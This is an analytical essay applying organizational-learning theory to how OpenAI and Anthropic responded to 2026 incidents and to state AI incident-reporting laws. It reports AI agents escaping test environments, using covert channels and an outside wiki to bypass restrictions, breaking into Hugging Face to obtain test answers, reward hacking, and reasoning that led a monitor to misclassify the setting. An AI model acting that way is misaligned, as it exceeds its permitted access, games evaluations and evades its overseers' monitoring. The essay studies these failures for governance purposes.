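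OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 fits Product X rather poorly on this test, because the testers voiced their doubts and OpenAI released the update anyway. That is closer to the night before the *Challenger* launch, when engineers warned of the danger and were overruled. A lab with this problem needs to give objections more weight, and encouraging people to speak up will not be enough. Barkett and colleagues propose that labs answer safety objections in writing and let objectors take them to someone outside the management chain that wants to ship. They think AI labs already show the same pattern as NASA, and they cite safety researchers who left and said publicly that their employers put products first. These accounts support the comparison, but they don't show how common the problem is, because people who resign in protest are not a representative sample.

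### What an outsider can ask

Outside investigators don't depend on a lab's director for promotion, so they can ask why the director ignored a warning. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions about a July 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The questions include how strong the barriers were, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it to the risk. OpenAI's employees could ask these questions too, but the one about earlier incidents concerns their colleagues' judgment, so it could easily trigger a defensive routine. Someone looking for double-loop learning would also ask which goals made it seem reasonable to run the test that way.

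Barkett and colleagues recommend a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents independently of the industry and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review of incident reporting in nine American industries, Wei and Heim (2026) count the board's lack of power to punish among the reasons companies cooperate with it.

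Wei and Heim stress that after a report is filed, somebody has to investigate the incident, classify it, compare it with others, make a change and check whether the change worked. They find that this cycle is immature in AI, where researchers and companies have not even agreed on how to investigate incidents. They also want reporting systems to accept near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

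### What three state laws require

California passed its law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template in which the laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

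Arnold and Llerena point out that all three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. The flattering update probably wouldn't have qualified either, since the model didn't escape OpenAI's control or deceive the company.

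A developer does not have to say much about a qualifying incident. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it has 15 days to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Illinois requires much the same within 72 hours, which is also New York's deadline. Neither California nor Illinois requires the developer to explain what caused the incident or name the decisions that led to it. California also exempts the reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies.

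The laws come closer to a lab's assumptions by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, reviews safeguards before release, and responds to incidents. The developer sets the thresholds itself. California and Illinois require a review at least once a year, and a developer that makes a material change must publish its justification within 30 days. A lab that leaves its framework unchanged after an incident does not have to explain why, although that is when Argyris and Schön would most want an explanation.

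In their terms, the laws make part of a lab's espoused theory (what it says it does) a legal obligation. Illinois also requires a check on the lab's theory-in-use (what it actually does). From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this duty as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must explain any material deviation from the requirements and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the authority they need. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million, rising to as much as $3 million for later violations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

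An auditor could therefore discover that a lab ignored its own launch threshold. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible or whether commercial goals influenced it. The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, though it isn't allowed to tie the payment to the result. So these laws mainly govern what labs disclose and, in Illinois, whether they follow what they disclose. A lab could go further by committing in its framework to review its launch criteria after any serious incident, and it would then be legally required to do so.

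### When scrutiny makes people guarded

More scrutiny could also make people less willing to report errors. If they already hide errors to avoid embarrassment and threat, the risk that a report may lead to a fine or lawsuit gives them another reason to do so. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly cite fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some firms deliberately keep fewer records because they expect opposing lawyers to read them, which leaves a later inquiry without the evidence it would need.

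But compulsion has worked in some places. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. A company can become more careful without becoming more candid. That may be a good result for the public, but it wouldn't explain why the company had been careless.

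Wei and Heim propose separate systems for learning from people and for punishing them, because systems that try to do both are rare and tend to undermine themselves. In aviation, regulators can impose penalties, while NASA runs a voluntary reporting system because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, which the regulator generally cannot use for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

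This system is hard to copy because companies may not join or stay. NASA runs a similar one for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be difficult to recruit too, because they compete closely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data.

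## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests. Both companies published long accounts of what they changed. Identifying which governing variable each change affected, if any, again requires interpretation.

### OpenAI's first repair

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel, and that agents were using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to similar activity in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to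 stop it.

The agents' activity continued until it knocked out an internal software service on July 4. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service. It resumed testing on July 7, and the next day agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages. When Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI learned on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

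The July repair was single-loop learning because OpenAI fixed the service but kept the assumption that it could safely keep running such tests once it had closed the holes. Some employees knew that agents had been communicating in this way, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or why it mattered, so they had little reason to question that assumption.

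The published facts suggest this happened because the people who saw the signs didn't think they were important. A defensive routine could also explain it, but that explanation is less simple and fits the facts less well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this misjudgment more alarming than a failure to notice the signs. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, he calls it a "complete and utter failure of security and security culture." He also points out that OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response," but wrote in its technical report the same day that they "could have." By writing "should," OpenAI admits that staff applied the wrong standard, whereas "could" is also compatible with a sound standard and bad luck. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response.

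### The August measures

On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. By itself, the pause changed no governing variable. OpenAI also had a separate reason to slow down, because preliminary evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safeguards against dangerous capabilities. The framework already called for halting development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI may have paused partly to follow an existing rule.

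The hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run is better evidence of a change. OpenAI would not proceed until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, and it ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. The governing variable was the assumption that an unreleased model needs fewer safeguards than a released one. OpenAI now says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and it has made evidence of alignment a condition for training as well as release. As announced, this change is double-loop learning, although neither August post specifies how much evidence would be enough.

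OpenAI also widened its monitoring because of the same change of assumption. It already had automated systems that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but they did not cover the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring for training and tests that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Extending an existing tool would normally count as single-loop learning, but OpenAI also revised its reason for the earlier limits, which was that it considered other work riskier.

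OpenAI also changed what it rewards. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized channel. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents had earned rewards during training after getting around their restrictions. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that give credit for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But it still wants agents to keep working on hard problems, and its technical report calls persistence crucial for complex tasks. So this is single-loop learning for the company, at least until it has to choose between a model that stops when it should and a higher-scoring one that doesn't.

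The new rules on stopping a run come closest to reversing a norm. In June, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the August rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The burden of proof now falls on whoever wants to continue. NASA's managers should have kept it there before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

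The new arrangements were soon tested. On September 20 another internal model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If this was one of the most severe alerts, staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to restart the affected model's training from scratch. It seems to have become more willing to halt its work than it was in June, though it still had trouble stopping a run quickly.

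OpenAI also reconsidered what it should report. It had known about agents that used an outside wiki to communicate, but regarded this as another instance of misbehavior it had already documented in its research, SiliconANGLE reports. It later conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand," according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. By late September it was publishing reports on individual cases, including the escape of September 20. This is also double-loop learning, because deciding to report events even when nobody's security was breached changes what the company counts as a failure. Under the old practice, the authorities heard only in September that an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June.

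### Anthropic's changes before and after July

Anthropic made its largest change to training before it disclosed three incidents on July 30. By the spring it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which a model earns its rewards, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of those in use, and each had to be fixed and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

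The freeze put the quality of the training tasks ahead of the speed of producing them, and the new review was meant to keep it there. This counts as double-loop learning because Anthropic changed a governing variable after an inquiry into its errors. Practice did not fully match the new priority, however, because human reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, a single-loop correction that should help if the old criteria were vague. It would help less if reviewers felt pressure to keep training supplied or had stopped paying attention. An OpenAI employee known as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes in an earlier post, warns that people tire of reading false or minor alerts and stop looking.

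Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This drive began in early April, before the July incidents, after Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. Anthropic put security first for a few months, which does not show that its lasting priorities changed. By Anthropic's own account, the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the three incidents occurred.

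Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found the three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic describes in a later assessment. The company came across the records of the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. In a single-loop correction, it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

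Anthropic revised its explanation of the cause more fundamentally. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the tests should not have been connected to the internet and the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Researchers later reran the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored carrying on, and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their stated beliefs.

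Anthropic at first counted the error as a badly configured test, then corrected this to a badly behaved model in a badly configured test. This correction was double-loop learning in Argyris's sense. As a result, Anthropic added pre-release tests for these behaviors, including a misconfigured task that a model cannot solve without going outside the permitted limits. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

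Anthropic reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The rules it had adopted in August already kept cybersecurity tests offline by default but allowed exceptions, so the suspension reversed a judgment that some tests were worth running on the live internet. If Anthropic restores access once monitoring improves, the suspension will have been a single-loop correction. A lasting decision to accept less realistic tests would come closer to double-loop learning.

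### What the critics could see

In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs and failed to fully answer most of his earlier questions. One was how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized limits. Another was whether there had been incidents besides the three, and there had been. Casar also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the three incidents. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports his point.

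Anthropic had told Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, but he replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. The later assessment partly met this objection. Anthropic published the full transcript of the incident that worried it most, along with results of its experiments. It found that the safeguards on one released model would have blocked the three original incidents. It also disclosed a weakness that a company concerned only with its reputation would probably have left out. A new monitor for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the worst of these incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

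Mowshowitz mainly criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as ordinary engineering. He sees monitoring and security as backups for when alignment fails, and thinks OpenAI was wrong to present all three as mutually reinforcing safeguards. He credits OpenAI with taking expensive steps but thinks most of them address symptoms. In Argyris and Schön's terms, he is accusing it of single-loop learning. OpenAI answers that future incidents may not resemble this one and that it is prioritizing general techniques. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security. Mowshowitz's criticism is more persuasive about the sandboxes and monitors than about the largest training run, which OpenAI made conditional on evidence of alignment.

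OpenAI limited what outside reviewers could examine. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers June 26 to July 13 and concentrates on the last week of that period. The earlier episodes in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The reviewers could therefore establish a good deal about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had questioned the assumptions behind its tests.

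OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future affected its judgment in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The employees who carefully worded their memos about Product X were under similar pressure, although they were paid by the company.

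The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the root causes of the worst incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

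### Whether a lab can change its own pace

Casar also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished. Anthropic's position in mid-August was that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies were openly diverging while both prepared to go public. Going public made delay especially awkward, because a company about to sell shares wants to show investors that it is growing.

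OpenAI said its pauses came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but it gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Some of OpenAI's research resumed in August under the new controls, but the largest run stayed on hold, and the September suspension stopped more work. The delay to Astra can't have been very long, since ARC Prize was publishing test results for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August.

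Pausing may also have been in OpenAI's own interest. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that no company wants to train models that keep breaking out of their containers and exposing it to lawsuits. If so, the August pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act when safety and self-interest conflict. Mowshowitz accepts much of this but thinks a company has to start somewhere, and that one that won't stop when it has little to lose is unlikely to stop when it has more to lose.

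Both companies argue that a lasting slowdown requires coordination. Anthropic says it already puts safety before speed in its own decisions, and wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism to guard against a race to the bottom across the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for tools that would let labs and countries coordinate. The companies reason that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to less careful competitors, so the world may be no safer. This is plausible for a slowdown of years. But OpenAI slowed down alone in August, so the argument is a poor excuse for refusing a pause of a few weeks. The argument can also work as a defensive routine, because a lab that blames its competitors for its speed doesn't have to examine its own reasons for going fast.

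Coordination has legal risks too. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit makes it riskier for labs to discuss the pace of development with one another, but it doesn't prevent a lab from setting its own pace.

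OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web (November 2026), reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The proposal would make the pace of AI development depend on safeguards, the kind of change in a governing variable that the August pause left open. But it requires an agreement that does not yet exist.

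Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because both companies had found reward hacking in that training and linked it to their incidents. The two companies were now debating how to measure a limit, which is some progress, but neither had committed to one.

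### What moved the safety frameworks

The companies' safety frameworks provide a check on this, because a lab that revises one has to put its new priorities in writing. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* added that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause allowed competition to lower the standard, though under conditions that included a public acknowledgment and an assessment that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

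Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Kaplan told the magazine that it made little sense for one company to keep such commitments while its competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic had questioned an assumption behind its policy, rejected it and changed the policy. This fits Argyris and Schön's definition of double-loop learning, and it weakened the commitment.

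In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary findings about Astra, OpenAI promised a revision that points toward stricter rules. It said it would bring its new safeguards for training and release together in the framework. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in these the labs loosened their commitments because of competitors and tightened them after a failure and a warning about their own models. A good test of OpenAI's revision is whether it keeps the clause about competitors, because OpenAI could then still respond to another company's carelessness by lowering the standard it raised after the Hugging Face incident.
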